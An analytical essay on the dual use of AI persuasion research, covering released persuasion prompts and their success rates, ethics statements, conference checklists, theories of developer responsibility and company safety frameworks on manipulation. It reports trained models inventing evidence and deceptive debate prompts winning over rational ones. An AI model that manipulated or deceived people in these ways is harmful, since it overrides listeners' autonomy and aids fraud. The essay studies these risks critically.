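The prompts that the *MA²P* team has already released matter more than the knowledge base it has promised, although the knowledge base sounds like the riskiest release in the table. It records how often each of seven principles of influence, such as appealing to authority, has succeeded in fields such as health and finance. With GPT-4o-mini as the persuader, an ordinary prompt succeeded in 45% of test conversations. *MA²P*'s agents succeeded in 66% with an empty knowledge base and 79% after 500 practice conversations. If the team withheld the knowledge base, an imitator's success rate would therefore be 13 percentage points lower only until they had run 500 simulated conversations of their own, which is cheap.

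The usage notes, like an honesty instruction in a published prompt, work only if users choose to follow them. All these success rates come from tests in which GPT-4o-mini also simulated the listener and the judge, so they may be a poor guide to how the system would do with people.

Nozue and colleagues wrote the longest and frankest of the six statements. Their prompt worked especially well on simulated people who had firmly decided not to donate, persuading 50% of them, compared with 34% for a prompt with ten strategies and 8% for a plain one. They called this a "cause for concern" and acknowledged that emotional appeals and time pressure can cause anxiety.

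Nozue and colleagues propose three layers of protection. The first is to use a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, such as GPT-4o. This looks weak, since standard GPT-4o readily promoted conspiracy theories for Costello and colleagues. The second is a detector that would block messages likely to put too much pressure on a listener or exploit a vulnerable one, but nobody has built it yet. The third is a human operator who would approve each message before the listener saw it. This would be practical in call centres and sales, where Nozue and colleagues hope to use their system to support staff. But the operator would work for the seller, so the listener would still have nobody looking after their interests.

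Nozue and colleagues argue that their system is easier to control than one trained by reinforcement learning because its strategies are written out in the prompt. A simpler safeguard would have been to remove time pressure from that list of strategies. Only 1.6% of the messages from their most successful version used it, so removing it would probably have made little difference to the results, and anyone who copied the prompt would have got the milder list by default. Emotional appeals would have been harder to give up, since they made up about a quarter of the messages.

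Zeng and colleagues say their system avoids manipulation because it infers personality from the conversation instead of from fixed stereotypes. This may make the estimate fairer, but a manipulator would also want an accurate estimate. They stress consent and user autonomy, yet the system they describe never asks the listener to agree to be profiled. The training also penalises the program when someone who has agreed to donate changes their mind. A charity might reasonably want firmer commitments, but so would a fraudster, and reconsidering often saves victims from fraud.

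Their results are less alarming than their design. The program learned from a model that predicted how people would respond, but the model explained only 15.5% of the variation in donations and 1.5% of the variation in whether people agreed to donate. A system that learned from such poor predictions may not persuade people much better than a simple prompt, though no test on people has settled this.

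Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on "truthful, welfare-improving persuasion". It comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what information to reveal to a rational receiver. The receiver knows the rule, so the messages are informative even though they are selective. But the trained model writes free text, and its reward depends only on how far the receiver moves towards the target position on a seven-point scale. The reward doesn't penalise false claims, and a similar reward led Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors to invent more evidence. The effect in Cheng and You's experiment was modest, with the average shift over three rounds rising from 0.21 to 0.38 points after training.

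The disclaimer from Ma and colleagues is accurate, because a system tested on simulated people is not ready for real ones. But a fraudster could try it without meeting a responsible company's standards. The small size of the improvement limits the risk. Their reinforcement learning raised the share of simulated donors who committed to give from 43% to 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 100 test scenarios. For misuse, it may matter more that their model did about as well as systems built on GPT-5.5 and is small enough for many organisations to run themselves.

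Dönmez and Falenska warn that developers could use their findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups, and they "advise against such efforts". They had three language models answer posts from the Reddit forum Change My View, using nucleus sampling. Nearly all the answers expressed trust in the person they were arguing with. Crowdworkers then compared GPT-3.5's answers with human replies that had changed the poster's mind, and judged GPT-3.5's answer more likely to do so in 83% of cases. The crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, so this is weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion.

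The paper probably adds little for anyone who ignores that advice, since an earlier study of the same forum had already found that matching the other person's tone made replies more persuasive. Dönmez and Falenska could have made a stronger case for publishing by saying so. None of the six ethics statements includes an estimate of how much difference publication would make, or describes a test of how much the work would help someone with bad intentions. Guo and colleagues did run such a test on their misinformation playbook, so even a university team can do it.

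Persuasion methods also appear in papers with other aims. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve the reasoning of language models. They began with 35 debating prompts in seven styles, held tournaments judged by a model, discarded the weaker half of the prompts and had a model write variations on the rest. Prompts earned points for convincing the judge, whether or not they were defending the right answer. In one run, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 rounds, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Prompts that won more debates also tended to lead the judge to the right answer more often. A reviewer who looked only at the stated aim would have no reason to think about persuasion, but the code is public and someone else could use it to develop sales scripts.

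### Professional codes and conference rules

Researchers write these statements partly because their profession expects it. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which the ACL has adopted, computing professionals should consider whether people will use the results of their work "in socially responsible ways". The code doesn't specify how to judge this or what to do if the answer is no.

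Conferences have turned this general duty into specific submission requirements. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement of broader impact in 2020. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible harm to society. ACL conferences have also made ethics statements mandatory, according to Kaffee and colleagues, and use a checklist for responsible research.

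Researchers complete both the statement and the checklist at the end of a project, when they have a finished method and want to publish it. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, recommended that research leaders review downstream consequences earlier in a project and praise colleagues who identify them. It also wanted conferences to consider these consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for the riskiest papers. A separate process would suit persuasion research, because reviewers who can assess a training algorithm may know nothing about fraud.

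Kaffee and colleagues thought the existing checklists neglected dual use, so they wrote eight questions to add to them. The first asks whether researchers explained the intended use of what they made. The next four ask whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation. The last three ask whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to think about it, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use.

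Someone publishing a re-ranking method for persuasion would have to answer yes to the question about manipulation, but so would the inventors of nucleus sampling and almost anyone else who improves a text generator. A yes therefore doesn't show whether a method is designed to change minds or only makes sentences more coherent. Researchers who answer yes are also not asked how much their method would help a manipulator or what they intend to do about it.

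There is no separate question about fraud. Survey respondents had named crime as a risk of dialogue systems, but Kaffee and colleagues left it out because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions would cover it. A careful author would mention romance scams under manipulation, since they manipulate their victims, but a hurried author might consider only the examples given there, disinformation and polarisation, and answer no.

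The answers to the last two questions depend more on the researcher's institution than on the paper. A researcher who has thought carefully about misuse must still answer no to both if their university offers no training and its board reviews only the treatment of participants. If enough researchers answered no, a conference would at least have evidence to show universities.

Kaffee and colleagues defend the short format by pointing to medicine, where simple checklists have proved the most effective at reducing human error. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a nurse can check on the spot whether a patient has an allergy, while authors who answer the question about manipulation have to predict what strangers will do. A question about something authors can check, such as whether their reward model scores false claims as highly as true ones, would be more like one on a medical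 checklist.

### Do impact statements change what researchers do?

A sceptic would call all this a formality in which authors write a paragraph because the conference demands one, reviewers see that it is there, and the research goes ahead as planned. Kaffee and colleagues discuss a related criticism by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who argue that checklists treat software as a set of separate modules and shift responsibility away from the people who create them. Kaffee and colleagues reply that a checklist can only start a discussion and should not be the end goal.

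There is little direct evidence on whether statements about persuasion research affect researchers' conduct, but a review of a related field gives the sceptics some support. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, where the potential for misuse is hard to overlook. Researchers recognised that their work was dual-use in 57% of the papers, but reported taking countermeasures in only 15%, or 33% if general advice on defence is included.

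Researchers who recognised the problem gave general defensive advice in 52% of their papers, compared with 9% of the other papers. They offered concrete countermeasures in 23%, compared with 4% of the others, or about seven papers against one. The gap in concrete countermeasures is too uncertain to establish a difference, but too large to dismiss. Even a clear difference would not show that writing about misuse causes people to guard against it, since researchers who worry about misuse are likely to do both.

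Statements can also understate what researchers have done. In 43% of the papers on attacking agents, the researchers did not release their code, without giving security as the reason. Some may have kept it back as a precaution, while others may have wanted to protect a commercial advantage or avoid the work of tidying it up. The persuasion papers by Zeng and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues are equally unclear, since neither explains why there was no release. Researchers could easily give the reason in a sentence, which would let other teams learn from the decision.

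The best argument against calling the exercise a ritual comes from the study of industry researchers. Two of those who doubted the value of assessing harm to society could at first think only of malicious misuse. After discussing the question with the study team, they identified ways people might misuse their research by accident and agreed that these were worth writing about. A blank box on a submission form may not have the same effect as that discussion. The clinic whose chatbot exaggerates would be an example of accidental misuse that a good warning could prevent.

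Funders have more leverage than conferences because a team that needs a grant has to satisfy the reviewers before it can begin, while an author can fill in a conference form in ten minutes after the work is finished. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) describes the Ethics and Society Review, which tries to make project funding conditional on researchers' engagement with the ethical and social effects of their work. Its designers included dual use among the subjects to discuss, and according to Kaffee and colleagues, the designers' trial found that the review influenced the resulting proposals. That influence may not extend to what a team eventually publishes.

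## Arguments about what developers remain responsible for

Anyone who asks researchers to plan for misuse assumes that researchers bear some responsibility for what strangers do with their work. Many people deny this, but the two sides often mean different things by "responsible". It can mean that someone contributed causally to a harm, which would have been less likely or less severe without their action. It can also mean that they are to blame for the harm, which requires that they were also at fault, judged by what they knew or should have known at the time. Or it can mean that they have a duty of care to people whom their work might still harm.

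A developer may have contributed to harm, been careless, or have a duty to help, and any one of these can be true without the others. Holtzman and colleagues, who invented nucleus sampling, may well have contributed to some fraud, because so many people have used their procedure, but hardly anyone would blame them. A team that posts a dangerous tool has been careless even if nobody downloads it and it causes no harm. A team that was blameless when it published can acquire a duty later, for instance if a bank asks for help recognising scams that use its method.

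### Intended and predictable outcomes

In 1999, when persuasive technology meant things like heart-rate monitors and financial software, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed ethical principles for its designers. They judged persuasion by its motive, methods and outcome. For example, three people might urge a stranger to eat more fruit, one out of concern for the stranger's health, one to earn money for the family farm, and one hoping that some of the fruit is bad. All three intend the stranger to eat more fruit, but their motives differ, so their intention is not enough to judge them.

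On this account, designers are always responsible for the outcomes they intend, but they are responsible for unintended outcomes only if those were reasonably predictable. If someone persuades a stranger to eat a kumquat and the stranger dies of an allergic reaction, the persuader is not responsible, because few people have that allergy. The persuader would be responsible if the allergy were common.

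Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander turned this into eight principles. Designers should not pursue outcomes that would be wrong to pursue without the technology, or act from motives that would be wrong in ordinary persuasion. They must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome of the technology's use. They should respect users' privacy as much as their own, and closely examine any design that passes personal information to a third party. They should disclose their motives and methods unless doing so would undermine an otherwise ethical goal. They must not misinform users, and should never try to persuade others of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. Breaking more of these principles increases a designer's risk of doing wrong, but Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander did not treat each one as an absolute prohibition.

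Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander wrote their principles for people who make products. The developer of a published method has no users, so the principles about privacy and disclosure apply mainly to whoever deploys it. The principle against misinforming applies more directly, since a scorer that rates true and false claims alike can easily be used to misinform. The principle about predictable outcomes also applies more directly, because it makes no exception for misuse by criminals. It is less clear what "taking responsibility" would involve. For a simulated baby that discourages teenagers from becoming parents, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggested an emergency switch in case it cried on the night before an exam, but a published method can't be fitted with one.

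### Recklessness and negligence

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas offers a more exact standard. People are reckless if they knowingly impose an unreasonable risk on others, and negligent if they don't notice such a risk but should have. A risk is reasonable if the likely benefits justify it. Courts use similar ideas to decide legal liability. Douglas argues that scientists should meet this standard like everyone else, because knowledge is valuable but does not outweigh everything else that people value. She judges what scientists should have foreseen by what competent colleagues could have foreseen.

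This standard does not depend on what researchers were trying to do. Williams-Jones makes the same point about bioethics in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, where debates about AI often start from researchers' intentions. Contact-tracing tools built to protect public health during the COVID-19 pandemic still raised worries about long-term surveillance. Williams-Jones would rather ask who is in a position to notice a risk and what they can do about it.

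If researchers are judged only by what their colleagues would have noticed, they can be cleared of negligence because their whole field was inattentive. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, helped design the first computerised banking system in the United States. He told MIT's newspaper in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) that the system's social effects had never crossed his mind, because the technical problems were hard and the work was "just too much fun". He later came to think that computers had helped banks avoid reforms such as decentralising. His colleagues would probably have missed this too, so by their standard he was not negligent.

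Dialogue research has the same problem. In the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, fewer than half of the respondents thought about dual use often or always. It is fairer to judge a team by what it would have learned from reasonable enquiries, including a conversation with someone who investigates fraud.

### Tool neutrality

One common defence of developers is that tools are neutral. One of van Miltenburg's respondents accepted that people could use text generation maliciously but did not see how that was specific to the technology. A careful defender can admit that tools have effects and still argue that a general method increases everyone's power, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it. On this view, developers could never publish anything if they had to answer for their worst users.

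That description fits nucleus sampling well but re-ranking for persuasion badly, because re-ranking selects replies for how well they persuade the listener. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander made a similar distinction between a megaphone, which carries any message unchanged, and technology that responds to people in order to change what they think or do. They held the makers of the second type more accountable, even if they were only programmers building what they were told to build.

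Weizenbaum attacked the related excuse that scientists cannot know how others will use their work. He told ben-Aaron that a helicopter can be a gunship or rescue people from a mountain pass, and that in an ideal society nobody could say in advance which it would be. But developers live in an actual society, he argued, and can see who is waiting for their inventions. He overstated his case by claiming that every recent triumph of technology was used mainly for military purposes, which is untrue of computers now. His reasoning still applies to persuasion. OpenAI has described fraud networks that use its chatbot to write to their victims, so a team that publishes a persuasion method in 2026 can't plausibly say it has no idea who might want it.

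Van Miltenburg gives a different reason, which is that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, and in return they should ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it. This is persuasive as an appeal to public-spirited researchers, but it would not bind companies or hobbyists, whereas the argument from foreseeable users binds all three groups.

### The fraudster's free choice

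Another defence is that, although the method matters, the fraudster decided to steal. On this view, blaming the developer for that decision treats the fraudster as someone who had no choice once the paper was published. It also makes honest people's freedom to publish depend on what the most dishonest readers might do.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, following the ethicist Kenneth Andersen, thought that one person can be fully responsible for an act while another is responsible too. If Brian persuades Fannie to murder Jeff, both are responsible for the murder, even though Fannie chose freely. The example is a limited guide to developers' responsibility, because Brian wanted Jeff dead, while a developer who publishes a method does not want anyone defrauded. It still shows that a later free choice does not automatically clear everyone who acted earlier.

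A developer who publishes carelessly is better compared to a pharmacist who leaves the drugs cabinet unlocked overnight. A thief who takes the pills chooses freely to do so, but the pharmacist had a duty to lock the cabinet because thieves exist. A duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing would be pointless if their wrongdoing always cancelled it. However, a pharmacist who writes a textbook also occasionally helps a poisoner, and nobody expects textbooks to be locked away. Whether a publication is more like the unlocked cabinet or the textbook depends on what it contains.

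In the murder example, Fannie is fully responsible for what she was persuaded to do, because she knew what she was doing. But a fraud victim who put money into a company that did not exist is not fully responsible. Listeners share responsibility for what they do after honest persuasion, but manipulation takes away much of what would make them responsible.

### Leaving misuse to regulators

Researchers can also argue that controlling misuse is somebody else's job, because their expertise is in models rather than crime. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a dispute in bioethics between those who trust scientists to regulate themselves in good faith and those who think this overestimates scientists' ability to assess security risks. If thousands of researchers each decided privately what was safe to publish, the results would be arbitrary, and nobody elected them to make such decisions. A regulator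 can consult police, banks and patients, and the public can hold it to account.

Douglas replies that scientists could hand over this responsibility only if another body took it on. That body would need the power to inspect and stop research while it was under way, and it might still miss dangers that the scientists could see. Researchers who want to keep their freedom must therefore also accept this responsibility.

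The facts support Douglas here. Williams-Jones observes that governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to circulate. In persuasion research, ethics boards consider the people in the experiment, and conferences receive the method once it is finished. Until someone takes on the job of considering everyone else, researchers can't say they have handed it over. But the worry about their competence is a good reason for them to seek advice rather than rely on their own guesses about criminals.

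### Replaceability as an excuse

The claim that someone else would have published the method anyway is partly a prediction about consequences, but people also use it as an excuse. Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that, as an ethical principle, the argument would permit anything, because a murderer could say the same.

In comparing publication to murder, he overlooks a difference. Murder is wrong no matter how many other people are willing to commit it, but publishing a method is wrong, if at all, because of the harm that follows. If exactly the same harm would have followed anyway, it is hard to say what the developer did wrong.

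A team does not show that it took reasonable care by pointing out that the harm would have happened without its paper. Suppose two careless teams publish the same method in the same week, and a fraudster uses it. Each team can truthfully say that the fraud would have happened without its paper. If that were a complete excuse, neither team would be at fault, even though no fraud of this kind would have happened if both had been careful. Being replaceable does reduce the difference a team made, which matters in assessing its causal contribution.

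If a rival would have published the method a month later, the rival would also have delivered its benefits a month later. A team that uses this excuse to avoid blame for the method's victims therefore cannot consistently claim credit for the patients it will help.

### Weizenbaum on ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, one of the first programs that could hold a conversation, in enough detail for other programmers to build their own. The program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X meant. If ELIZA found no keyword, it made an empty remark or went back to something the user had said earlier.

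The rules were in a script separate from the program, so other people could adapt the method to new uses. Scripts already existed in Welsh and German. The most developed ones imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" seems to be asking for a reason, not out of ignorance about boats. Users credited the program with knowledge and insight that it did not have.

Weizenbaum hoped that publishing ELIZA's method would keep people from being fooled by it. Once someone explains such a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". But Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A decade later, Weizenbaum wrote that even very short exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".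 His explanation could help only people who had read it and kept it in mind while typing. Developers who expect a published description to protect the public from a persuasion method face the same difficulty.

Joseph Weizenbaum came to oppose the use that had made his program ELIZA famous. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not do some tasks, including psychotherapy. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed the book harshly and saw no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that patients of a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. He accepted that others might disagree, but wanted them to consider this harm first.

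Weizenbaum objected to what would happen if well-meaning psychiatrists used the method as they intended. Because this involves no misuse, his concern fits Hovy and Spruit's broad definition of dual use but not the narrow one in *Thorny Roses*. His concern is also hard to test, because a clinic could measure whether its patients felt less depressed, but not easily whether they had come to think less of themselves as people.

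In his book, Weizenbaum also asked researchers to give up projects whose side effects are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Douglas holds that nobody is at fault for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, but Weizenbaum saw being unable to foresee the effects as a reason to stop. Nobody can undo a publication or foresee everything that readers will do with it, so his rule would forbid publishing almost any dialogue method, including ELIZA.

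The rule makes more sense where the worst outcome is catastrophic. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes how scientists gave up their work on mirror bacteria and published a warning about the dangers. These organisms would be built from mirror-image molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. A method that makes an AI slightly more persuasive does not put the biosphere at risk, so Douglas's weighing of risks and benefits suits it better.

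### Christiano on human feedback

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and early 2021. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training teaches the original model to produce high-scoring answers. Re-ranking for persuasion uses a similar scoring model.

Christiano had worked on RLHF to make AI safer. Soon after ChatGPT's success, he published an assessment of whether he had done more harm than good, and concluded that he still stood behind the work. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it failed, and that several more ambitious safety proposals used the same components.

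The main objection to RLHF was that it had made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano thought that others would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

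Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. He saw RLHF as the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more weight to the free, convenient chat window and the stronger model behind it. They disagreed partly because they were counting different things. Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano found an increase of 2% to 5% in that total quite believable. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had shortened the time to powerful AI, which Christiano put at one to four weeks and Habryka at eight to sixteen.

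They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF if Christiano had not. Christiano expected that his colleague John Schulman's team would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case to him. If the likely replacement would listen to the same reasons for restraint, a developer who finds those reasons convincing should try telling the replacement before concluding that restraint is useless.

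Habryka also recalled that people had once defended work on RLHF by saying it might not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that the value was in doing it early. That is consistent, provided an early start helped safety research more than it helped products. Christiano conceded that some of the follow-up research he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so there was a case for having waited.

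Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, admired Christiano's honesty but thought he had only partly faced up to how much his work would speed things up. Nielsen compared practical safety work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so reliable controls help make the weapon worth having. In 2025 Nielsen added that people can easily repurpose the techniques behind safe systems to build less safe ones at lower cost. In persuasion research, for example, a scorer trained to mark down false claims could also be used to select them.

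Nobody can check whether the true figure was days or months, and Christiano was judging his own work. But he gave numbers and the assumptions behind them, so his critics could say which ones they rejected.

### Many hands

Several parties usually contribute to a harmful conversation. One devised the method, another trained the model, a third runs the service, and a user types the instructions. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. Each party can point to another that did more, and it can seem that none did enough to be blamed.

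Williams-Jones denies that sharing responsibility diminishes it. No single party can oversee how others will use knowledge once it moves into new settings, but each can do something at its own stage. A simple calculation supports this. If a fraud victim loses £8,000 and four careless parties split the blame equally, each share is £2,000. A fifth careless party would reduce each share to £1,600, even though the first four had behaved no better. Dividing the loss makes sense for compensating the victim, but it doesn't measure how carelessly each party acted, let alone what each should do next time.

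Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to spread responsibility along the chain, and say that permanently treating a technology as an extension of its creators leads to its "infantilization". They also insist that the chatbot itself cannot share responsibility because it is not a moral agent, even if it seems to lie or insult. They are right that a developer should not have to compensate everyone whom a system ever harms. But a clinic's duty to test its chatbot doesn't reduce a developer's duty to warn that a scorer ignores accuracy, and the patient has two protections if both do their part.

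Each party's responsibility also depends on what it controls. An honest clinic that operates the system has most of the continuing duties, because it can switch the system off. If the operator is a fraud ring, nobody will perform those duties, so precautions by the developer, the model company and the victim's bank matter more. This is awkward for developers, who cannot know in advance which kind of operator will use their work.

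Developers can also blame others in the chain for their own choices. When a respondent listed the poor treatment of crowdworkers as a dual-use issue, van Miltenburg objected that researchers can treat them better, and that calling the problem dual use would reduce researchers' responsibility to do so. Developers likewise choose what a scorer rewards, so if a clinic's chatbot exaggerates because exaggeration scored well, they share responsibility with the clinic, which should have noticed.

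Blaming developers for misuse can also cause harm. Williams-Jones warns that people sometimes use the term "dual use" to accuse researchers, which makes them keep quiet, or to justify broad restrictions that protect institutions more than the public. A team that discovers criminals using its code may say nothing if it expects to be denounced. Universities could reduce that fear by letting teams report misuse without an automatic inquiry into fault, while still holding them accountable for recklessness.

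### A health method reused for investment fraud

Suppose a university team publishes a re-ranking method for a chatbot that encourages people with high blood pressure to take their tablets. The method uses a scorer that predicts which reply will make a patient most willing to follow advice. The paper gives the full training recipe but not the trained scorer. A fraud ring follows the recipe with its own chat logs, marking the messages that came just before a victim paid. It uses the resulting scorer to sell shares in a fake company, and one victim loses £8,000.

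Everyone agrees that the ring that used the method is most to blame. The team that published it helped cause the loss if the victim would have lost less had the ring used an ordinary prompt. Further judgments about responsibility depend on the details of the case.

| View | Nobody could have foreseen the fraud | Foreseeable, recipe published | Foreseeable, trained scorer released too | Foreseeable, scorer restricted and banks warned |
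|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool neutrality | Not responsible | Not responsible | Harder to defend | Not responsible |
| Fraudster's free choice | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible, unless the team knew of the ring's plans | Not responsible |
| Division of labour | Not responsible | Not responsible if it obeyed the rules | Not responsible if it obeyed the rules | Not responsible |
| Replaceability | Excused if the ring would have had the method anyway | Often excused | Rarely excused | Often excused |
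| Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible, but has dealt with the risk |
| Douglas | Not at fault | At fault if the risk outweighed the benefit to patients | Probably at fault | Probably not at fault |

Foreseeability makes no difference under the first three views, so a team that could not have imagined the fraud bears the same responsibility as a team in which someone said at a meeting that scammers would love the method. That is a serious weakness, because most people would judge those teams differently. For Douglas, the second team was reckless if it ignored the warning and the risk was unreasonable, while a team was negligent if nobody in it thought of fraud but any bank investigator would have quickly mentioned it.

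Douglas also disagrees with Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander about a team that foresaw the fraud, took sensible precautions and rightly concluded that preventing strokes was worth the risk. She thinks the team did nothing wrong, while they think it must still take responsibility for what happened because the outcome was predictable. They disagree less than it seems if "taking responsibility" means helping to limit the damage rather than accepting blame. Weizenbaum might have objected to the blood-pressure chatbot even before any fraud, if it led patients to feel that a machine was managing them.

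The amount of detail published matters most to the excuse that misusers could have found the same help elsewhere. A fraud ring could have found the idea of re-ranking in the Chai Research paper, for instance, but a trained scorer is much harder to replace. The scorer is also less neutral than the idea because it has already been trained for a purpose, so releasing it is more like a pharmacist leaving the cabinet open than like publishing a textbook.

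But a scorer trained on patients might be useless for selling shares. The team could test this on simulated investors before deciding, and if the scorer did transfer, the team could not claim that it had no way of knowing. Douglas would also ask who benefits from the extra detail. If clinics can use the scorer just as well through a server the team controls, posting it for anyone to download adds risk for little benefit.

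Withholding details does not always stop an idea from spreading. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. McPhee published the remark in a book, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, though as far as anyone knows nobody built them. A team that keeps its scorer private but advertises how compliant it made people might similarly prompt fraudsters to work out how to build their own.

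If the team had included an accuracy check and the ring had deleted it, the victim would still have lost £8,000. Someone who judges only by results would conclude that the check made no difference in this case. By Douglas's standard, it was a reasonable precaution against careless clinics but not against fraudsters, who would obviously remove it.

If the team had instead restricted the scorer and warned banks before publishing, the ring might still have trained its own scorer and taken the money. The team would then have contributed to the loss, because the ring followed the team's recipe, but it would be hard to say what else the team should have done short of not publishing. Douglas's standard handles all these cases best, because it takes account of foresight, detail, precautions and the benefits to patients. Applying it well depends on how accurately the team estimates those benefits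 and the risks, which is another reason to ask outsiders.

### Duties that most views share

Each defence of developers also places an obligation on them. A developer who calls a method a neutral tool and holds users responsible for it has to describe it honestly, because users cannot take responsibility for properties the developer has hidden. For the blood-pressure method, this means stating that the scorer rewards compliance whether or not the advice is true, and reporting any tests in which the scorer favoured false claims.

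Even if fraudsters are responsible for their own choices, a developer may not help someone whose plans are known. If a stranger asks how to adapt the scorer to "investor deposits" and will not name a company, the team should not respond as it would to a hospital. Developers who leave misuse to regulators have to tell them about dangers that only the developers have seen. Developers who argue that a rival would soon publish the same work have to find out whether one really is close, and the argument does not excuse publishing anything the rival would have held back.

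Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander would add that developers should consider predictable misuse before they publish, and Douglas would add that they should take any precaution that is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Most researchers could accept both, and professional codes already give broadly similar guidance. Disagreement begins with precautions that sacrifice large benefits, such as withholding a method that would help many patients. The views in the table lead to different conclusions about these precautions, and people who share a view also disagree when they expect different amounts of fraud.

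Developers also have a duty to help after publication. Even a team that did nothing wrong should respond if a bank finds its method used in a scam, change the public code if a safer default would help, and warn clinics that use the method. The team should help for the same reason that a passer-by should make a phone call that could prevent a theft. It also knows the method better than almost anyone, and may be the only party that can tell the bank what to look for.

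## What company policies, laws and courts require

Few of these duties legally bind someone who only publishes a method. AI companies' safety policies and most new AI laws apply to models and products. A method's inventor could in principle be liable under general negligence law, but a victim would have to link a loss to a technique that usually leaves no trace in the conversation.

### OpenAI drops persuasion, Google adds manipulation

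OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version, a 2023 beta, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would have reached the top level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o above "low" only on persuasion.

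The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it covers. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would address the rest through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

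That definition excludes nearly all the harms that a persuasion method is likely to cause. If the average fraud victim lost $10,000, a model would have to help defraud 20 million people to cause $200 billion in damage. The harm from a manipulated election would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars. The decision is therefore consistent with OpenAI's definition, but it is weak evidence of whether persuasion is dangerous by a more ordinary standard.

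One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is vague and hard to test for before release. Experiments can measure how far a model shifts opinions, but deciding what size of shift should stop a release is much harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it is still learning to assess.

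The subject has since returned in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The company wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European rules. It sets graded risk levels for the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing beforehand. This fits the influence operations that OpenAI caught on its own service, but not the misuse of open-weight models.

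In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, still marks the level as exploratory. Google recommends only moderately strict protection for the weights of such a model, partly because it expects that society can defend itself. This expectation is optimistic for political persuasion, because detectors are unreliable and public education is slow.

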